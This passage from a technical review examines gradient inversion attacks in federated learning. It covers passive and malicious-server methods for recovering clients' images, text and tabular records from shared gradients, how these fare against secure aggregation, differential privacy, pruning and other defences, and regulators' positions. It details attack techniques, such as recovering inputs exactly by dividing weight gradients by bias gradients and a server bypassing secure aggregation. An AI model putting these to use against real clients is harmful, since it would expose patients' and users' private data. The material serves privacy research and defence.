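| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 100% | 72.2% | 4.8% |
| HARUS (phone sensors) | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| EMNIST (handwritten characters) | 67.2% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
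| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

The paper's conclusion claims 94–100% recovery for the passive setting in general at batch sizes up to 128, but at 128 this holds only for ImageNet and CIFAR-100. The result is still strong. At the same width, SPEAR++ recovered fewer than half of its batches of 100, though its figures count whole batches, while the table counts individual examples.

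A random network can isolate single examples because real images all resemble the average image to some extent. A neuron whose weights line up with that average is active for nearly every image, while one whose weights point against it is active only for unusual images. These rarely active neurons isolate the first examples. If each neuron were instead active for each example independently with probability one half, the chance that a given neuron isolates one of 100 examples would be about 1 in 10²⁸.

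Unusual examples therefore leak first. In the ImageNet batches, these were noticeably darker than the rest. Leaking in this order is bad for privacy, because the unusual records in a medical table may well belong to patients with rare conditions.

### When the process stalls

The process stops when every neuron that still has a nonzero gradient is active for at least two unrecovered examples. In one batch of 256, five passes removed 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 examples, and then no neuron isolated any of the remaining 195.

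With Luby's codes, the receiver almost certainly recovers every piece if the number of combinations is slightly larger than the number of pieces and the sender chooses the combinations at random with the right distribution of sizes. This guarantee doesn't carry over to gradients, because the data and the weights determine which examples activate which neurons. The observer can't isolate an example in the middle of the batch until they have removed enough of the examples around it.

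Recovery tends to drop suddenly, as it did on CIFAR-100, from 100% to 24.7%. Each example that the observer removes makes it easier to isolate others, so if the first few passes succeed, the observer can often recover the whole batch. This may also explain why results on the two CIFAR datasets, which contain similar pictures, differ so much at 128.

The attack as described can also reject a correct input when the batch contains exact duplicates. If a neuron is active only for two identical examples with the same label, the ratio is the correct input, but the bias derivative is twice the predicted one. An observer could avoid this by also testing for multiples of the predicted derivative.

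### What a malicious server adds

An honest-but-curious server depends on whichever neurons happen to isolate examples. A malicious server can choose weights and biases that isolate more of them.

Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues isolated single examples in *When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (2023) by using weights that keep each neuron inactive for most inputs. According to Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, this attack recovered about half of a batch of 100 examples in one round with a layer of 1,000 neurons. *Robbing the Fed* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2022) sorts the examples by some overall measurement, so that neighbouring neurons activate for sets that differ by at most a few examples and the server can subtract one neuron's gradient from the next. According to *ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), this second attack usually needs an extra layer at the front of the model and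 works best with about four times as many neurons as examples.

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's own active versions mainly alter the biases, so that the number of examples activating each neuron roughly follows the distribution that Luby's codes need. One version uses a batch of similar data to choose the biases. It recovered every HARUS record in batches of up to 512, and more than 98% of the images in CIFAR-10 batches of 350. The other version uses no data and assumes that inputs behave like pixel values. It recovered 98% of an ImageNet batch of 300 but only about 11% of a HARUS batch of 300, hardly more than the passive attack did.

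Their comparison with Boenisch and colleagues' method is less informative because they used one setting for all eight datasets, and with it the original design recovered nothing from CIFAR-10. Diana and colleagues used a setting meant for CIFAR-10, and the same method recovered 57% of a batch of 64 in one round on a small convolutional network.

ARES targets models that don't start with a fully connected layer. The server isolates examples at a fully connected layer further in, which gives it that layer's inputs, and then has to work back to the images. As with R-GAP, there are often too few equations to determine the images exactly. ARES therefore looks for the simplest image that fits, meaning one that an image-compression format could store with few numbers. The result is an estimate, though often a very good one. On a small convolutional network and ImageNet pictures, the average PSNR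 was 105 for a batch of 32, 91 for 64 and 42 for 256.

Fowl and colleagues' attack scored only 15 to 17 in the same tests, but Gong and colleagues ran it without its extra layer, so the images had to pass through ReLU layers that removed about half of their values. The low scores are mostly evidence that the attack needs the extra layer.

Gong and colleagues also derive an upper bound of about 0.25 on the mean squared error and convert it into a guaranteed PSNR of 54. That conversion is correct for pixel values from 0 to 255, but the bound seems to assume inputs with a variance of about 1, where an error of 0.25 would allow a poor picture. The measured scores are therefore better evidence of reconstruction quality than the guarantee.

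### Several rounds on the same data

A server that can query the same client repeatedly doesn't need to isolate every record at once. In Diana and colleagues' 2025 attack, the server gradually moves the boundary between records that activate a neuron and those that don't. When two positions of the boundary differ by one active record, the difference between their gradients contains that record alone. The server tests a thousand positions per round, one for each neuron, and in the next round searches the gaps that still contain data. This method recovers records in the interior of the data as easily as those at its corners.

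With 1,000 neurons and 4,096 HARUS records, the attack recovered 0.15% of the records after one round, 71% after ten and 99.98% after 50. Boenisch and colleagues' method, repeated 50 times, recovered 2.2%. But their method did better in a single round on small batches, recovering 51% of 32 records compared with the attack's 33%.

The server in the 2025 attack can tell when a gap is empty, but not whether it contains one record or two. It stops searching a gap narrower than a chosen width, so if two records are closer together than that, it returns a mixture of them without warning. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) fixes this with an attack called VGIA, which can certify that a gap contains a single record.

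An attacker can test whether a gap holds a single record by comparing the gap's contribution in two rounds with different weights in the later layers. If the gap contributes 2x_1 in one round and 5x_1 in the next, the two vectors are multiples of each other, so they probably come from one record. If the gap contains two records, their shares change by different factors, for example from 2x_1 + x_2 to 5x_1 + 3x_2, and the vectors point in different directions. VGIA applies a version of this test to several neighbouring gaps together. The proof assumes that the records in a gap are linearly independent, which can't be true if the gap holds more records than the table has columns. In practice, this doesn't seem to matter because the gaps narrow quickly enough.

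VGIA recovered all 2,048 census records and their incomes in 11 rounds, with no false records, and had certified them all by round 12. The 2025 attack needed 20 rounds, even though it was given the ideal width at which to stop. After four rounds it had found nearly 1,000 correct records and about 430 false ones, and a real attacker couldn't have told them apart. VGIA can also recover numerical targets, such as the incomes here. Once the bias gradient has fixed the scale, the server knows both the prediction and the derivative of the loss with respect to it, and can calculate the target from them.

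The table compares the malicious attacks at their best reported batch sizes.

| Attack | Rounds | Result | What the server must know about the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boenisch and colleagues | 1 | About half of 100 examples | Some similar data for tuning |
| Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, active | 1 | 98% of 300 ImageNet images | Nothing beyond a typical pixel range |
| Gong and colleagues | 1 | Good likenesses of 256 ImageNet images on average | That inputs are normalised and compress well |
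| Diana and colleagues, 2025 | 50 | 99.98% of 4,096 sensor records | The range of values |
| Diana and colleagues, 2026 | 11 | All of 2,048 income records | The range of values |

The attacks that take several rounds need the same client to compute a gradient on the same full dataset each time. A hospital that takes part in every round could meet this condition, but a phone that the server selects once is exposed only to the single-round attacks.

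### Could clients notice?

All of these attacks assume that clients use whatever model they receive without checking it. A client that did check would have a good chance of catching most of them.

Gong and colleagues treat the unchanged architecture as the main practical advantage of ARES, but they didn't measure whether clients would detect its altered weights. In the fully connected layer it attacks, all neurons have the same weight vector, which random initialisation and ordinary training never produce. A client could see this by comparing two rows of the weight matrix.

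Diana and colleagues' 2025 attack also uses identical rows, and in the published experiments the last layer's biases are 10²⁵. These biases make the model give every class nearly the same probability, so on ImageNet the client's loss would be about 6.9 for every picture. That loss is normal for an untrained network, but mid-training it would be a large, sudden jump. VGIA avoids the enormous biases, and its inventors describe it as less detectable, but they didn't test this, and its first layer also has identical rows.

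Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's active versions are probably the hardest to spot, because the weights can be ordinary random numbers and only the biases look unusual. A client could still compare the biases with those of the previous round, or count how many of its examples activate each neuron. Carletti and colleagues' checks are of this kind, but they predate the 2026 attacks.

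## Where exact recovery fails in practice and what defences change

The exact attacks assume that the observer has one client's update, computed in a single gradient step and left unperturbed. The update must also be stored with enough digits and be large enough to stand out from rounding errors. Real federated systems break some of these conditions on purpose and others by accident. Several changes that defeat gradient matching barely affect the division that recovers a fully connected layer's input.

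### When the server sees only a sum

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that gives the server the sum of the clients' updates but none of the individual ones. In the usual design, each pair of clients agrees on a random mask for every entry, which one client adds and the other subtracts. Suppose three clients have the values 0.5, −1 and 2 for some weight:

- Clients 1 and 2 share the mask 7, clients 1 and 3 share −4, and clients 2 and 3 share 10.
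- Client 1 sends 0.5 + 7 − 4 = 3.5, client 2 sends −1 − 7 + 10 = 2, and client 3 sends 2 + 4 − 10 = −4.
- The server adds these to get 1.5, which is the true sum.

In practice, masks are whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, so a single masked value looks random. Because the masks cancel, the model loses no accuracy beyond some rounding. The main drawback is the extra communication. With n clients, the original protocol needs on the order of n² messages per round, although later versions need a nearly constant amount of communication per client.

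The protocol does not protect the sum itself, which an honest-but-curious server can still attack, as Huang, Gupta and colleagues pointed out in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021). If 100 clients each contribute a gradient from 20 examples, the sum is equivalent to the gradient of a batch of 2,000. That batch is far too large for SPEAR, but the server can still recover an isolated example exactly, without learning which client it came from.

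The protocol also gives little protection to a very small federation. If two hospitals train together and both see the sum, each can subtract its own update to get the other's. A malicious server can get around the protocol by sending all clients but one a model whose first-layer neurons are inactive. Those clients' first-layer gradients are then zero, so the first-layer sum is the remaining client's gradient.

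### Several local steps

Under FedAvg the weights change at every local step, so the identities might seem useless. At the first layer, though, the input x is the data itself and doesn't change. If a client has one example and takes T steps of plain gradient descent, the changes in W and b are

ΔW = −η(∇z⁽¹⁾ + … + ∇z⁽ᵀ⁾)xᵀ and Δb = −η(∇z⁽¹⁾ + … + ∇z⁽ᵀ⁾)

where ∇z⁽ᵗ⁾ is the output gradient at step t. Dividing a row of ΔW by the matching entry of Δb still gives x exactly, and the observer doesn't even need the learning rate.

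Suppose the example layer has ∇z = (0.5, −1) at the first step and (0.25, −0.75) at the second. These sum to (0.75, −1.75), so the top row of the summed weight gradient is (0.75, 2.25, 0.75). Dividing that row by 0.75 gives (1, 3, 1).

When the client has more examples, each contributes one outer product to the update, however many steps the client takes. A client with 600 examples returns something like the gradient of a batch of 600, even if it trains in minibatches of 50. This update is harder to split into individual examples than the gradient of a real batch of 600, because SPEAR depends on zeros in the gradients with respect to the layer's outputs. Once these gradients are summed over steps, an entry stays zero only if the neuron is inactive for that example at every step.

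Recovery also depends on the optimiser. Momentum combines the steps in the same way for W and b, so it preserves the ratio. Adam does not preserve it, because it rescales every entry separately. Its first step moves nearly every weight by the same amount, so the observer learns little more than the signs of the gradient entries.

Local training can do little to protect the text used to train a language model. The attack in *SOMP* (2026), which extends DAGER, recovered film reviews from GPT-2 with a ROUGE-1 score of 99.1 after two local epochs (passes over the client's data) and 95.7 after 20. The learning rate was 0.0001, so the weights probably changed too little to disturb the subspace that the attack uses.

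Gradient matching suffers much more, because it compares the client's update with a gradient at known weights. In the proof by Du and colleagues, which uses a network with the logistic loss, every gradient after the first shifts the margin that the observer calculates. They also tested a standard search on batches of four CIFAR-10 images:

| Local steps | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
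| LPIPS (lower is a closer likeness) | 0.019 | 0.123 | 0.150 | 0.192 | 0.252 |

They expect attacks to fail at the hundreds of steps common in practice. But part of the reconstruction error comes from the attack rather than the update. *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (Ghosh and Bhattacharya, 2026) models the steps that the server doesn't see. The server knows the weights at the start and the end, so the attack draws a curve between them. It averages the gradients of the candidate images at seven points on the curve and compares the direction of this average with the client's real update. It then adjusts both the images and the curve.

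| PSNR on CIFAR-100 images | 100 steps | 250 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Single-step search (Geiping and colleagues) | 15.0 | 12.3 |
| Best earlier attack that uses a curve | 25.8 | 20.3 |
| Ghosh and Bhattacharya | 26.5 | 23.2 |

A PSNR of 26.5 means a typical pixel error of about 5% of the full range, which leaves a small photograph easy to recognise. But these reconstructions have an average LPIPS of 0.149, and Du and colleagues call anything above 0.1 unrecognisable. Their threshold seems too strict, unless the two papers computed LPIPS differently. Ghosh and Bhattacharya tested only small networks, with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, so their result doesn't show that the attack works on large networks.

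### Clipping and noise

Differential privacy limits how much any one example can affect what an observer sees. A randomised procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set S of possible outputs,

P(output in S, given D) ≤ e^ε · P(output in S, given D′) + δ

With small ε and δ, the distribution of outputs the observer sees is nearly the same whether or not the example was included. This guarantee holds against every attack, including future ones.

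The standard method for neural networks, DP-SGD, changes each training step as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of each example separately.
2. If a gradient is longer than a chosen length C, shrink it to length C.
3. Add up the gradients and add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry.

The client has to add the noise before sending anything. Noise that the server adds later protects people from users of the finished model, but not from the server.

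Clipping alone does not prevent exact recovery by division if the client clips ∇W and ∇b together. The example layer's full gradient has length √15, or about 3.87, so clipping it to 1 multiplies every entry by 0.258. The top row becomes (0.129, 0.387, 0.129) and its bias derivative becomes 0.129, and dividing them still gives (1, 3, 1). If the client clips ∇W and ∇b separately, the observer can still recover the input's direction but not its scale. Du and colleagues found that clipping had almost no effect on gradient matching either, even when it was strong enough to damage accuracy.

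Noise changes the ratio. If the client adds noise of ±0.1 to the bias gradient (0.5, −1) and leaves ∇W unchanged, every estimate is a multiple of the true input, and the table gives the multiple.

| Noise on ∇b | Top row | Bottom row | Plain average | Least-squares combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.83 | 1.11 | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| (0.1, −0.1) | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

In the first case the two errors have opposite signs and mostly cancel. In the second they don't, and the bottom row alone does better than either combination.

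Small derivatives again cause the largest errors. If a third neuron has a true bias derivative of 0.01 and noise of 0.1, its ratio is only 0.09 times the input. In the first case, adding this neuron lowers the plain average over three rows to 0.68 times the input, while the least-squares combination stays at 1.02. Bouros and Liavas weight the rows in the same way when they estimate the affine hull of a batch, and say this is necessary when the gradient is noisy.

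Noise on the bias gradient alone only changes the scale of a single example, which hardly matters for a photograph. DP-SGD also adds noise to ∇W, and its effect is easy to calculate. For one example, the combined length of ∇W and ∇b is ‖∇z‖√(‖x‖² + 1). Suppose the client shares only this layer's gradient and clips it to C, which leaves ‖∇z‖ = C/√(‖x‖² + 1). An observer who somehow knew ∇z exactly, and combined all the rows in the best way, would still have an error in each entry of x with standard deviation

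σC / ‖∇z‖ = σ√(‖x‖² + 1)

The number of neurons cancels out, so a wider layer doesn't help the observer. For x = (1, 3, 1) and σ = 1, the error is about 3.5, larger than any entry of x. For a 32 × 32 colour photograph with typical pixel values of 0.5, the error is about 28 at σ = 1 but only 0.028 at σ = 0.001. At the smaller σ, the PSNR is about 31, so the picture is still clear.

Kalikman and colleagues found that TIGER still scored above 70 on ROUGE-1 at noise levels up to 0.001, where DAGER recovered almost nothing. Testing only DAGER would have made that much noise look like an effective defence. Many such experiments also add noise without clipping, which gives no formal privacy guarantee because one example's gradient can be arbitrarily large.

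Adding enough noise to stop the attacks makes the model less accurate. According to Huang and colleagues, earlier work found that it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 30 percentage points, although pretraining and batches of several thousand examples make the drop smaller. In a simulated medical federation, *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues, 2022) also found that noise added by clients improved protection but made the model worse. DP-SGD needs more memory too, because it computes a separate gradient for each example. *AEGIS* (2026) reports 35–49% more memory use in tests on three language models.

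### Pruning and low precision

Clients often shrink their updates to save bandwidth, for example by pruning, which sets the entries smallest in magnitude to zero. Pruning tends to keep the rows that an observer would choose anyway. The example layer's gradient has eight entries, six in ∇W and two in ∇b. Pruning the three smallest zeroes three entries of 0.5, all belonging to the top neuron. The bottom row (−1, −3, −1) and its bias derivative −1 survive, and dividing the row by the derivative still gives the input (1, 3, 1).

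Zhu, Liu and Han suggested that pruning more than 70% of the gradient would protect images. Huang and colleagues warned that this figure came from a weak attack. In the *AEGIS* comparison, DAGER still scored above 39 on GPT-2 after the client pruned 99% of the gradient.

Rounding numbers to fewer digits is also weak protection unless it is extreme. The 16-bit format bfloat16 changes each number by at most about 0.4%, so a ratio of two rounded numbers is off by less than 1%. Rounding disrupts threshold tests like DAGER's more. On LLaMA-2 13B with 16-bit gradients, DAGER scored 100 on financial news but only 42 on dialogue summaries. *AEGIS* attributes this to thresholds chosen for 32-bit numbers. TIGER, which has no such threshold, also works on quantised gradients.

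Du and colleagues got their best trade-off from 2-bit quantisation, which leaves four possible values per gradient entry. It stopped the attacks they tried on ResNet-18 and reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 by at most five percentage points. However, they tested gradient matching on image networks. The result may not hold for a fully connected first layer, where an observer could average over hundreds of coarsely rounded rows.

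An attack can fail because the observer computes with too little numerical precision, which can make a model look safer than it is. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, attacked YOLOv8-nano, a small network that finds objects in pictures. The quantity that the search minimises changed by only about 10⁻¹⁰ between a random starting image and the true one. The search couldn't detect this difference in single precision and needed double precision to work at all.

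### Weak signals from trained models

As a model learns, ∇z shrinks for the examples it predicts well. Du and colleagues trained nine image networks for 100 rounds on CIFAR-10 and attacked them in every round. Reconstructions were good only in the early rounds. For VGG-11, PSNR fell below 10 after about 15 rounds and stayed there.

A smaller ∇z doesn't by itself stop an attacker from recovering the input by dividing ∇W by ∇b, because the two shrink together. Even gradient matching can still work. Zhang and colleagues used it to recover most of their wine and breast cancer records from classifiers already trained for 30 epochs.

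Training does help when there is also noise. DP-SGD doesn't clip a gradient shorter than C but still adds noise of the full size, so an example that the model predicts well is hidden better than the formula above suggests. Examples that the model still gets wrong have less of this protection.

### Models that start with something else

Most image models don't apply a fully connected layer to the raw pixels, so the observer has to work back through convolutions or search for an input that would produce similar gradients. Batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values by the mean and variance of the current batch, makes the search harder. Huang and colleagues found that the attack by Geiping and colleagues had been given the private batch's means and variances, and that without them it failed to recover a recognisable ImageNet picture.

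Clients often send a running average of these statistics, but Valadi and colleagues showed how to recover the batch values from it. The usual rule is new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × batch value. If the server sent an average of 2.0 and gets back 2.1, the batch value was (2.1 − 1.8)/0.1 = 3.0. Recovering these values strengthened their attack, but all three object detectors they tried still resisted it when clients trained in the normal way. YOLOv8-nano leaked only when clients used fixed statistics.

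To check that the attack wasn't just too weak, they moved from a random image towards the true one in small steps. At each point they tested whether a step towards the true image improved the attack's objective more than random steps of the same length. For many modern networks it didn't, so a better optimiser starting from a random image would probably fail too. They conclude that images are unlikely to be recovered in modern high-performance setups, even from a single example.

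Small design choices also affect how well the attack works. Du and colleagues found that removing the biases from a simple convolutional network raised LPIPS from 0.004 to 0.033, while removing ReLU lowered it to 0.001. They also found that an attacker can reconstruct inputs better from part of the gradient than from all of it. Using only the gradient of GoogleNet's first multi-kernel block, which holds 2.3% of the parameters, gave an LPIPS of 0.088, compared with 0.205 for the full gradient.

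### Masking the layers that leak

*AEGIS* hides only the gradients that known attacks on language models use. It makes three changes on the client:

- It freezes the attention layers, so their weight gradients are exactly zero. This removes the subspace that DAGER tests words against.
- It adds noise to every row of the embedding gradient. Without noise, only the rows of words in the text are nonzero, which is the leak that McMahan and colleagues mentioned in their footnote.
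- It adds noise to the weight gradients of the fully connected layers that follow attention, because these have the same low-rank structure.

Blocking only one source of leakage isn't enough. On GPT-2, DAGER scored 100 with no defence, 51 with frozen attention alone, 100 with noisy embeddings alone, and 2.7 with both. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, stayed about the same for GPT-2 (26.0 before, 25.6 after) and improved for GPT-2-XL. Memory use fell by 10–24%.

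The proofs cover less than the experiments. One shows that the frozen layers return zero. Another shows that, after the noise, a present word's embedding row is on average only slightly longer than an absent word's. Neither proof rules out other attacks, whereas differential privacy does. *AEGIS* reports in its text that every defended score is 0.5 or less, but its table for decoder models shows scores of 2 to 9. The attack nearly fails in either case.

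An attacker who knows the defence does better. With 30% of the true gradient kept in the fully connected layers, an attack on those layers still scored 27 on GPT-2. Keeping none of it lowered the score to 2–3, but those layers then receive only noise. Against GRAB, an attack that searches for matching gradients, the defence reduced the score from 66 to 28 on film reviews but only from 53 to 46 on Wikipedia text. On dialogue summaries the score rose from 39 to 53, though that test used three sentences.

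Past failures of such defences are a reason for caution. InstaHide mixed each private image with a few others and flipped the signs of random pixels. Carlini and colleagues trained a network to recognise which encoded images shared a private image, and used it to recover the private images of a small dataset. Soteria prunes selected parts of one layer's gradient. In the *AEGIS* comparison, DAGER still scored about 100 against it on the smaller language models, and Soteria roughly doubled their perplexity. Valadi and colleagues cite work in which attackers worked out which neurons dropout had switched off, so dropout gave no reliable protection.

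*Gradient Leakage Defense with Key-Lock Module for Federated Learning* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2023) proposes a private key that changes how the client's normalisation layers scale and shift their inputs. The server can't run the same network without the key, which obstructs gradient matching. But if the network starts with a fully connected layer that has a bias, the key affects that layer's gradients only through ∇z, which cancels when the server divides the weight gradient by the bias gradient. The server could still read off the input.

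### How large is the risk?

Du and colleagues call gradient inversion "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible", and Valadi and colleagues largely agree. Kalikman and colleagues, who mostly tested different things, argue that failed attacks may understate the danger.

| Study | Data and model | What the server receives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Images, mostly convolutional networks | One gradient, or up to 10 steps | Works early in training, on small images and batches |
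| Valadi and colleagues | Images, modern classifiers and detectors | One update, no formal noise | Improbable for the most realistic models |
| Ghosh and Bhattacharya | Small images, small networks | 100 or 250 steps | Recognisable images |
| Zhang and colleagues | Short tables, fully connected first layer | One example's gradient, trained model | Near-exact records |
| *SOMP* | Text, GPT-2 | Up to 20 local epochs | Almost all words |
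| Kalikman and colleagues | Text, models of up to four billion parameters | One gradient, some with light noise | Most words |

Differences in data type and first layer explain most of the disagreement. In text models, the observer knows the vocabulary, and the first attention block contains fully connected layers. Models for tabular data often start with a fully connected layer. Modern image models have neither a known vocabulary nor fully connected layers this early.

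The sceptical studies also leave out the strongest relevant attacks. Du and colleagues say that without malicious behaviour a closed-form attack can recover only a single image from a shallow model, but SPEAR recovers whole batches. Valadi and colleagues exclude closed-form attacks partly because these typically need a malicious server, although SPEAR and DAGER do not. They do limit their claim to images and to gradient matching without a learned model of the client's data, and they say it may not transfer to other kinds of data.

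The optimistic and pessimistic results are therefore compatible. An honest-but-curious server poses little risk to a federation that trains a modern detector on large photographs, with many local steps and secure aggregation. The risk is serious for a few hospitals that train a small network on tabular patient data and send plain updates, especially if some updates come from only a handful of patients.

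### What regulators have said

Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. Sweden's data protection authority concluded that the local weights might contain sensitive information that an attack could expose, and the providers didn't extend the project. Valadi and colleagues present the case as an example of what can be lost when risk assessments are unclear. But the authority's caution looks reasonable, because the model was trained on tabular data and there were only two participants. According to Valadi and colleagues, Swedish regulators have since become more favourable to federated learning where organisations assess the specific risks.

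Guidance since 2024 has moved towards such case-by-case assessment. *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), published by the UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, advises assessing the risk that an attacker observes gradients or a single client's update, and suggests combining federated learning with other privacy techniques.

In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board issued an opinion on AI models, as Armangau (2024) reported in *EU data watchdog sets terms for AI model's legitimate use*. *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR*, by the French data protection authority CNIL, explains that under this opinion a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is highly unlikely that anyone could identify people from its parameters or extract their data by querying it. The opinion is about models,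 but under FedAvg a client's update is a model trained on that client's data. If its first layer is fully connected and the client has few examples, the update would probably fail the test.

In June 2025, Spain's data protection agency (AEPD) and the European Data Protection Supervisor warned in the *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* against assuming that the exchanged data or the finished models are anonymous. They called for a technical and legal analysis in each case.

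In July 2026 the Board published draft guidelines on anonymisation. According to the law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the guidelines treat anonymity as relative, following a ruling of the EU's Court of Justice. The same data can be personal for one party and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it. Under this approach, a plain gradient could be personal data for a server that holds the weights and can recover training data by simple division, while the same gradient behind secure aggregation might not be.
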